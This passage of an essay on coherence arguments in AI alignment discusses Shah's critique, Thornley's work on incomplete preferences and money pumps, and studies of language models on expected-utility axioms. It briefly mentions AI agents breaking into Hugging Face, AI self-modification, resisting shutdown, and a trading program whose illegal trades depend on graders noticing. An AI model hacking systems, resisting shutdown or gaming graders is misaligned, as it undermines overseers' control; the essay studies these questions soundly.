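Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, attacked step 4 in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible history, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. For any policy at all, Shah defines a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

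An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximizes U. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, which counts as an expected utility maximizer and cannot be exploited, but does not seek resources or try to survive. One reader objected that a robot that valued twitching would try to avoid breaking down. Shah replied that his robot is a random number generator wired to motors. If it breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour gives the highest score to breaking down at that moment.

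The formula needs a correction when histories can end. A commenter who had used the same construction in an earlier paper pointed this out. Suppose the policy is to act once and then switch off. Following it scores 2. An agent that refuses to switch off scores 0 for that step, but if it then follows the policy for ten more steps, it scores 11 in total. Departing from the policy therefore gives more utility than following it, although the utility function was meant to make the policy optimal. This can be fixed by scoring every later step 0 once the agent has departed from the policy. Refusing then scores 1 in total, and the policy is optimal again. Shah agreed and said he had assumed histories without an end, for which either formula works.

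The result depends on letting an outcome be a whole history. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. Starting with an apple, it pays a cent to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get an apple back. If outcomes are what the agent holds at the end, it has an apple again but three cents less, so it can't be maximizing a utility function that favours having more money. If outcomes are histories, an apple after three trades is a different outcome from an apple after none, and the agent may like trading. The same kind of redescription threatened to make the axioms trivial in the debate over Allais, and here it applies to everything an agent does. Limiting outcomes to snapshots of the world at one time would give the theorem more content. Shah replies that we have no reason to assume that an AI's preferences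 take that form, and that snapshots can't capture everything people care about.

He also considers an AI that could perfectly predict a deterministic world. This AI would never face a lottery, so independence and continuity would not constrain its choices, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would require only a consistent ranking of outcomes. If advanced AI would be just as dangerous in that world, the danger comes from which outcomes the AI ranks highest, not from the theorem.

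### What training adds

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that Shah's construction yields a trivial result only because it uses a trivial notion of outcomes. He reads the theorems as assuming some notion of resources and describing what it takes to use them efficiently. Once money counts as a resource, paying to end up back where you started is wasteful. Wentworth added that preferences over histories can rationalize less behavior when we know what a system would do in situations it never meets. Shah agreed that maximizing expected utility is then a real constraint. But he maintained that coherence arguments don't imply danger without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions an AI is likely to have.

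In 2026 Yudkowsky commented under Shah's post that the objection misses the point. He wrote that almost any training that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles, and that evolution did the same to animals. In his view, an agent could in principle value a history of circular trades most, but training would remove that preference. He cited a recent case in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought they could not have done this with such disordered preferences.

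Another commenter replied that an AI will behave like an expected utility maximizer if it cares about outcomes and is very good at bringing them about, but that its caring about outcomes is a separate premise, which Yudkowsky's point about training supports. The commenter accepted this premise as a strong default expectation, but thought that the lack of a proof leaves an important opening for alignment research. He imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who don't care about making play money and would rather push prices to numbers they find funny. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. A defender of coherence arguments answered that these players would soon run out of money, and those who traded consistently would then set the prices. That answer also relies on the environment, because success in a market is measured in money.

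A year after his post, Shah wrote that people are likely to build goal-directed AI. He had also come to think it more likely that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it, would produce powerful AI, so he expected such AI to be more goal-directed than he had before. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, broadly agreed with Shah but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had made it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments still describe a pressure on AI to become more coherent.

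The disagreement is now mostly about training. Yudkowsky's premise is plausible for systems that developers reward for results, but developers can also reward or penalize how a system gets those results. For example, a trading program could copy the most profitable strategy when that strategy is legal and otherwise make no trade. A utility function over the program's own actions describes it exactly, and the program is useful, unlike the twitching robot. Whether training would preserve this behavior depends on whether illegal trades score better, which depends on whether the graders notice them.

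### What the theorems prove

Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people cite for step 1 supports it.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it doesn't establish step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Expected utility represents an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | It doesn't involve dominated strategies |
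| Savage, and Bolker–Jeffrey | Other sets of axioms yield a similar representation, with probabilities derived from preferences | They don't involve dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns only beliefs |
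| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing this, but its proof requires a number for how well each action does in each circumstance, which incomplete preferences don't provide. Thornley finds the same gap in Omohundro's derivation. Omohundro overlooks completeness and treats the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity.

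An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms can even be indifferent between an act and another that dominates it, as *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) explains. Suppose there is one state for each positive whole number, and each has probability zero. Savage's framework allows this because it doesn't require the probabilities of infinitely many states to sum to 1. One act gives utility 0 in every state, and another gives 1/n in state n, so the second is better whatever happens. But the second act gives more than 0.001 only in the first 999 states, which together have probability zero, so its expected utility is at most 0.001. The same reasoning works for any positive number, so its expected utility must be 0, the same as the first act's. The example needs infinitely many outcomes and may never matter in practice, but it shows that maximizing expected utility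 doesn't guarantee avoiding dominated options.

### The money pump for completeness

Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she still has no preference once the dollar is added, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences violate completeness. She will still pick one if she has to, perhaps arbitrarily, so her choice doesn't show that she is indifferent.

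The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such preferences in 1997. Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a dollar taken away, and B the album. An agent prefers A to A-minus but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and can swap A for B, then B for A-minus. Neither swap goes against its preferences, so it may make both and end up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

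But the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy under which an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it considers worse than that option. After swapping A for B, it won't take A-minus, so it keeps B. Its later choice depends on the past, as in resolute choice. But keeping B doesn't go against the agent's preferences, because it has no preference between B and A-minus, whereas a resolute agent in the Allais tree has to turn down a gamble that it would by then prefer.

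The policy never requires an agent that foresees its choices to take something it likes less. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B if B is worse than A, which is a problem only if C is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, both B and C are worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A. The proof therefore assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. Thornley later wrote in a comment that he had become less sure that advanced AI would know its trades in advance.

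In Gustafsson's version of the money pump, the agent's preferences do compel it to lose. He assumes, as Hammond did, that what is rational at a choice depends only on the options the agent can still reach. On that assumption, taking A-minus instead of B can't be irrational, so the mistake must have been giving up A. Gustafsson infers that a rational agent keeps A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A-minus and B, and he uses this rule to build the pump. One commenter found the rule implausible, because an agent can safely go on to the later choice and then decline A-minus. Thornley adds that predicting AI behaviour requires a different assumption, that an advanced AI will in fact ignore the options it turned down earlier, though an AI that remembers those options has good reason to take them into account.

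The policy needed one correction. Suppose an agent turns down 10 for a coin toss that pays 30 or nothing, loses the toss, and is then offered 9. The original wording forbids taking the 9 because it is worse than the 10 the agent turned down. After a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the policy to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

Thornley challenges completeness. This matters for independence because Gustafsson's argument for the full axiom, like his arguments for transitivity and continuity, assumes completeness. But a sophisticated agent with the outright Allais preferences can end up paying the fees described earlier even if its preferences between other options are incomplete.

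Bales points out that nobody has a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may be willing to pay a penny to avoid any chance of a very bad outcome, however small. This looks strange but isn't a guaranteed loss, because the penny buys a little safety. Step 1 would therefore lack support even if the money pump for completeness worked, as Bales suspects it does when the aim is to model how AI behaves.

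### Replies to Thornley

Several commenters complained that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify. Yudkowsky defines it more loosely, as a theorem showing that if an agent avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour, we can view it as having some corresponding kind of consistency. Shah added that a plain-English account of a theorem always leaves out some of its assumptions, and offered a small theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip ever makes it pay more than it gets back. Then if it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand money to return from the third to the first. Shah acknowledged that this theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. Thornley replied that critics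 may use the term as they like, but on any reading either step 1 is false or it doesn't support step 3. This reply answers the objection to his argument, though the complaint still applies to his title.

Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing proof. He wrote that when an agent has no preference between two options, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction completes a cycle, and the rest follows from the complete class theorem. Thornley's policy blocks this, because an agent with no preference against a swap can still refuse it. But Yudkowsky also pointed out that passing up free money is dominated, even if nobody takes anything from the agent. Suppose the agent holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A-plus, which is slightly better than A. Wentworth had earlier proposed that agents with preferential gaps trade only for something they prefer, and such an agent would keep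 A and miss A-plus. Thornley criticizes the proposal for this, but his own policy, as worded, doesn't prevent it either, because an agent that keeps A at the start hasn't previously turned anything down. The policy needs a further rule that excludes, at the outset, any plan with a worse result than another available plan. The agent can follow that rule without acting against its preferences, since it has no preference between A and B or between B and A-plus.

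Other commenters argued that Thornley's agent will eventually act as if its preferences were complete, and that decision theory is about what agents do. Once the agent has turned down B for A, it must choose A over a slightly worse version of B, as if it preferred A. As it turns down more options, more of its later choices become fixed. Thornley accepts that this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but says it might take a very long time or never happen.

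Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested an AI that would need too many resources to compare everything, one that has learned incomplete preferences from people, and one that does nothing in unfamiliar situations. These examples are hypothetical and give no evidence about existing systems. Such systems may be closer to expected utility theory than they sound. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that satisfy the other axioms, with a suitable form of continuity. The agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. Such an agent obeys independence but has no single utility function to maximize.

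In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell assume a world that runs for a fixed number of steps, in which every action has a definite result and only the final state has value. They prove that some policies are optimal only if all final states have equal value. For example, suppose an agent can reach any state from any other at each step, but always stays where it is. Since it could have moved to any other state, staying is optimal from every starting state only if all states are equally good.

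This theorem avoids Shah's construction by giving no value to actions or histories. It doesn't meet Thornley's objection, because assigning a number to each final state already makes every pair of states comparable. An agent with preferential gaps between all the states might well stay where it is, since it prefers no other state to its current one. Because every action has a definite result, the agent never chooses between lotteries, so the theorem doesn't support independence.

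## Would an AI change itself to obey independence, and do today's language models obey it?

An AI that can rewrite its own code could change how it will choose later, an option that money-pump arguments usually leave out. At the start of the staged version of Allais's first problem, an agent with Buchak's preferences likes the plan of taking the sure million best, but it foresees that it would gamble later. Instead of paying someone to remove the gamble, it could alter itself to take the sure million when the time comes. Suppose the alteration is free.

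| What the agent does at the start | What it gets | Score by its original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | 0.9901 |
| Pays to remove the gamble | A, less the fee | 1, less the fee |
| Becomes an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities | B | 0.9901 |
| Binds itself to take the sure million | A | 1 |

If the agent binds itself, it avoids the loss without changing how it ranks plans. It still prefers A to B and D to C. In a staged version of the second problem it gambles as planned, so it still violates independence across the two problems. Becoming an expected utility maximizer would gain it nothing here, because the reformed agent would gamble. A reformed agent with other utilities might take the sure million, but no utilities make it strictly prefer both A to B and D to C.

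The agent has to bind itself early, because once the 89% chance of a million has gone, it wants to gamble and sees no reason to stop itself. It also can't list every future choice in advance, so it would need a general rule, such as following whatever policy it would have chosen at the start.

An agent that binds itself early may also come to look like an expected utility maximizer. With r(p) = p², the agent rejects a coin toss that adds 2 to its utility or subtracts 1, because the toss scores −0.25. But it accepts a package of three independent tosses, which scores about 0.09. A package of a hundred scores about 41.5, compared with an expected utility of 50. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many tosses, so an agent that judges its whole future at once will accept many small favourable bets that it would refuse singly. Its violations of independence would then appear mainly in rare,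 large gambles.

The LessWrong post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests economies as another kind of optimizer that violates independence and still lasts. If a farmer spends heavily on protection against a flood that never comes, he ends up poorer than he would have been and has less influence on what the economy produces. Adding a chance of a flood can therefore change what the economy "prefers" when there is no flood. The post calls this only a possible example, since nobody has a theory of how an economy protects itself from theft or invasion.

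### Pressure to become coherent

Grace describes three ways incoherence could lead to change. The agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it. Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Some utility function fits those choices. But if the assistant is driven by wishes for a better membership and for money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards.

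Grace expects an agent that makes its preferences coherent to end up with preferences close to those it started with. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than start to value one particular sequence of trades. Becoming coherent would then usually make an agent pursue ordinary goals with less waste, which is why she thinks the pressure towards coherence favours goal-directed AI.

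In a footnote, though, Grace doubts that an incoherent agent must want to reform by its own standards. An agent that pays to trade in a circle likes every swap more than the cent it costs. We see a loss because we count the cents and ignore the swaps, but the agent's preferences don't determine which to ignore. The objection is stronger for Buchak's agent, whose initial ranking of plans contains no cycle and places binding itself above becoming an expected utility maximizer.

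Makers and competitors can push an agent toward independence without its agreement. A developer that wants the highest expected profit has a reason to train out caution that costs it money. Grace doesn't estimate how strong such pressures are, and she notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

### Would an agent fill in its missing preferences?

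John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that self-modification does lead agents that violate completeness towards a utility function. They picture such an agent as two people who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

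Suppose John and David are equally likely to hold mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they refuse both offers, John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If John waives his veto on the first swap and David waives his on the second, these rise to 2 and 2.5. When one offer is more common than the other, they can waive each veto with a probability chosen so that the chance of anchovy stays the same and pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences would commit itself to more complete ones. They present the argument as a sketch and note some weaknesses, including that their agent looks ahead when it makes the contract but not when it trades.

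The conclusion would threaten Thornley's proposal in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) to train agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they stay useful without resisting shutdown. Thornley answered that the loss comes from the trading rule. An agent that ruled out dominated plans at the outset would discard only the plan of refusing both offers. It could still accept both offers, or accept only the anchovy or only the pepperoni. It has no preference among these plans, so it has no need to complete its preferences.

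This answer works for a single problem but leaves the agent less freedom over a series. Suppose it accepts only the pepperoni in one round and only the anchovy in the next. John's expected utilities then total 3.5 and David's 4.5, whereas accepting both offers in both rounds gives 4 and 5. An agent that plans for both rounds together must therefore reject the first plan too. The further ahead it plans, the more its choices resemble those of an agent with one utility function. But this agent already obeys independence, because it judges lotteries by expected utility under several utility functions, so the example doesn't show what an agent that violates independence would do.

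### How language models score on the axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on open models including Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. The independence test compared a model's choice between two lotteries with its choice after both were mixed with a third, and the score was the share of cases in which the preference stayed the same. The paper charts this score separately but doesn't give the figures in the text. It reports that models complied more when they reasoned before answering.

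The independence test is easier than it sounds, because a model could pass it and still violate independence in the cases where people do. In the sample question, the model is told to maximize its monetary gain and must choose between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option has the same chance of a larger prize and is otherwise identical, so Buchak's agent would choose it, and so would nearly everyone who makes the Allais choices. A model that fails has misread the question or answered at random.

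Tak and colleagues also reported strong ambiguity aversion, even with reasoning switched on. When drawing a red ball won, Qwen3-4B nearly always chose an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls over one with 50 balls in an unstated mix. This is only half of an Ellsberg test, because a model that assigned red a slightly lower probability in the second urn would make the same choice without violating the sure-thing principle, and a model indifferent between the urns could pick either. To find a violation, the experimenters would also have to test whether the model still avoided the second urn when black won.

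Other studies measure how closely models follow expected value, the average payoff in money. An agent that always maximizes expected value obeys independence, because its utility is the amount of money. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with such an agent. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with the agent's choices, while the correlation for conversational models stayed below 0.5. Comparisons between open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of this gap. However, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that reasoning models were no less prone than others to change their answers when a scenario was framed differently.

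Newer models follow expected value even more closely. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the sure amount that a model treats as equal to an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. That amount rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral on their scale. They suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value. Older models also came closer to expected value when the prompt asked for reasoning or showed all the options together.

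The pattern has exceptions. When the average payoff was $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol would give up about 8% of it for certainty, and Claude Opus 5 about 15%. Opus 5 was also more cautious when it chose on behalf of a person. Such caution is compatible with independence, because the models' utilities alone could explain it. But every gamble in the study had even odds, so the results reveal Buchak's risk function only at a probability of one half, while the Allais choices depend on how that function behaves near 0 and 1.

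*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews work on a wider range of preferences. According to this review, Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models mostly satisfy the expected utility axioms, though sometimes with unappealing goals. Ajayi and colleagues still found substantial incoherence in stress tests in 2026, so Andrews considers the strength of the earlier finding contested. Even a good overall fit could hide Allais violations, which may appear only in lotteries close to certainty.

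### Direct Allais tests are few

Published experiments that test recent models on Allais's problems are hard to find, and the clearest results come from older models. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* tested a version of GPT-3.5 in 2023 and found that it violated independence in the opposite direction from people. Puutio and Do tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-Mini and DeepSeek for four kinds of irrationality, and report that the models violated independence in 36% of cases on average.

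That figure is hard to interpret, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model picks the safer option 76% of the time in both of Allais's problems, regardless of its earlier answers. If we pair one answer from each problem, about 36% of the pairs will break independence, even though the model usually picks the safer option in both. The test that Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose for people would suit models well, since we can easily ask a model each question hundreds of times and check whether its majority choice changes between the two problems.

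Experimenters would also learn little from the original prizes about a model that nearly maximizes expected value. Option B is worth 1.39 million on average against 1 million for A, so the model would choose B and D even if it had a slight bias towards certainty. To detect such a bias, experimenters could lower the top prize to just above 1.1 million, where the options in each problem have almost the same expected value. Most models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* took the sure amount more often when the expected values were equal, though the reported results don't show whether they would switch once both options were risky.

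Another difficulty is that the Allais paradox appears in many textbooks, so a model may repeat the popular answers or the approved ones without weighing the lotteries. Ge and colleagues altered classic questions for this reason. It is also unclear how far a model's answer expresses a preference. In one example from Tak and colleagues, a model choosing between $20 and $30 writes in its reasoning that "Indifferent" is probably correct because it can't receive money, and then answers $30.

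Recent models can be inconsistent in other ways. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes 25,920 queries to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models often chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one, and their separate judgements often disagreed even at the highest reasoning settings. This shows that the gamble a model favors depends on whether it is asked to choose or to set a price, but it doesn't test independence.

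The independence axiom is different from the similarly named independence of irrelevant alternatives. The axiom concerns mixing two lotteries with a third, whereas independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third option to a menu not change the relative chances of choosing the first two. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that models ranked investments consistently, but adding a clearly inferior one could change how strongly they preferred one of the others. This was among the models' weakest results, but it is not evidence about how they choose in the Allais paradox.

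### What a violation would mean

Even a clean Allais pattern might come from incomplete preferences rather than a violation of independence, as in Levi's analysis. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting 1 million has a utility of 1. If the utility of 5 million is above 1.1, B is better than A and D is better than C. If it is below 1.1, A is better than B and C is better than D. An agent that hasn't settled on a utility for 5 million, and allows any value from 1.05 to 2, has no preference between the options in either problem. It may then choose A because A can't leave it with nothing, and D because D has the bigger prize.

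Helzner notes that choices between pairs of options can't show which of these readings is right. A better test would let a model answer that two options are incomparable, and would examine those answers separately. Tak and colleagues count such answers as failures of completeness, along with answers that change when the options swap places. An AI with a stable preferential gap and one that always picks whichever option comes first would therefore get similar scores.

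### Training models to be coherent

Andrews proposes using consistency checks to train models as well as to test them. Developers would not need to know the right answers to the artificial choices they generate. They would check whether any set of beliefs and utilities could explain the model's answers, and penalize the model according to how far its answers are from consistent.

To test decisions under uncertainty, a model would divide a budget between assets that each pay out in one state of the world. For example, one asset might pay if it rains and another might pay the same amount if it stays dry. The model might buy more of the rain asset when it costs twice as much as the dry one, but more of the dry asset when they cost the same. If each extra dollar is worth no more to it than the last, the first purchase implies that it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and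 the second that it thinks rain is no more likely, so no single belief fits both. Andrews's penalty is zero exactly when some belief and some utility function that meets this condition explain all the purchases. He knows of no such test on language models.

This would be a deliberate form of the pressure from makers that Grace describes, and it could push a model towards expected utility even if the model had no reason to change itself. A penalty based on Savage's theory would also train out ambiguity aversion, which Andrews says some people may want in a system that faces real uncertainty. Weaker standards, such as maxmin expected utility, would allow ambiguity aversion. Andrews also warns that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and aims, so developers would still need other ways to judge what it is trying to achieve.
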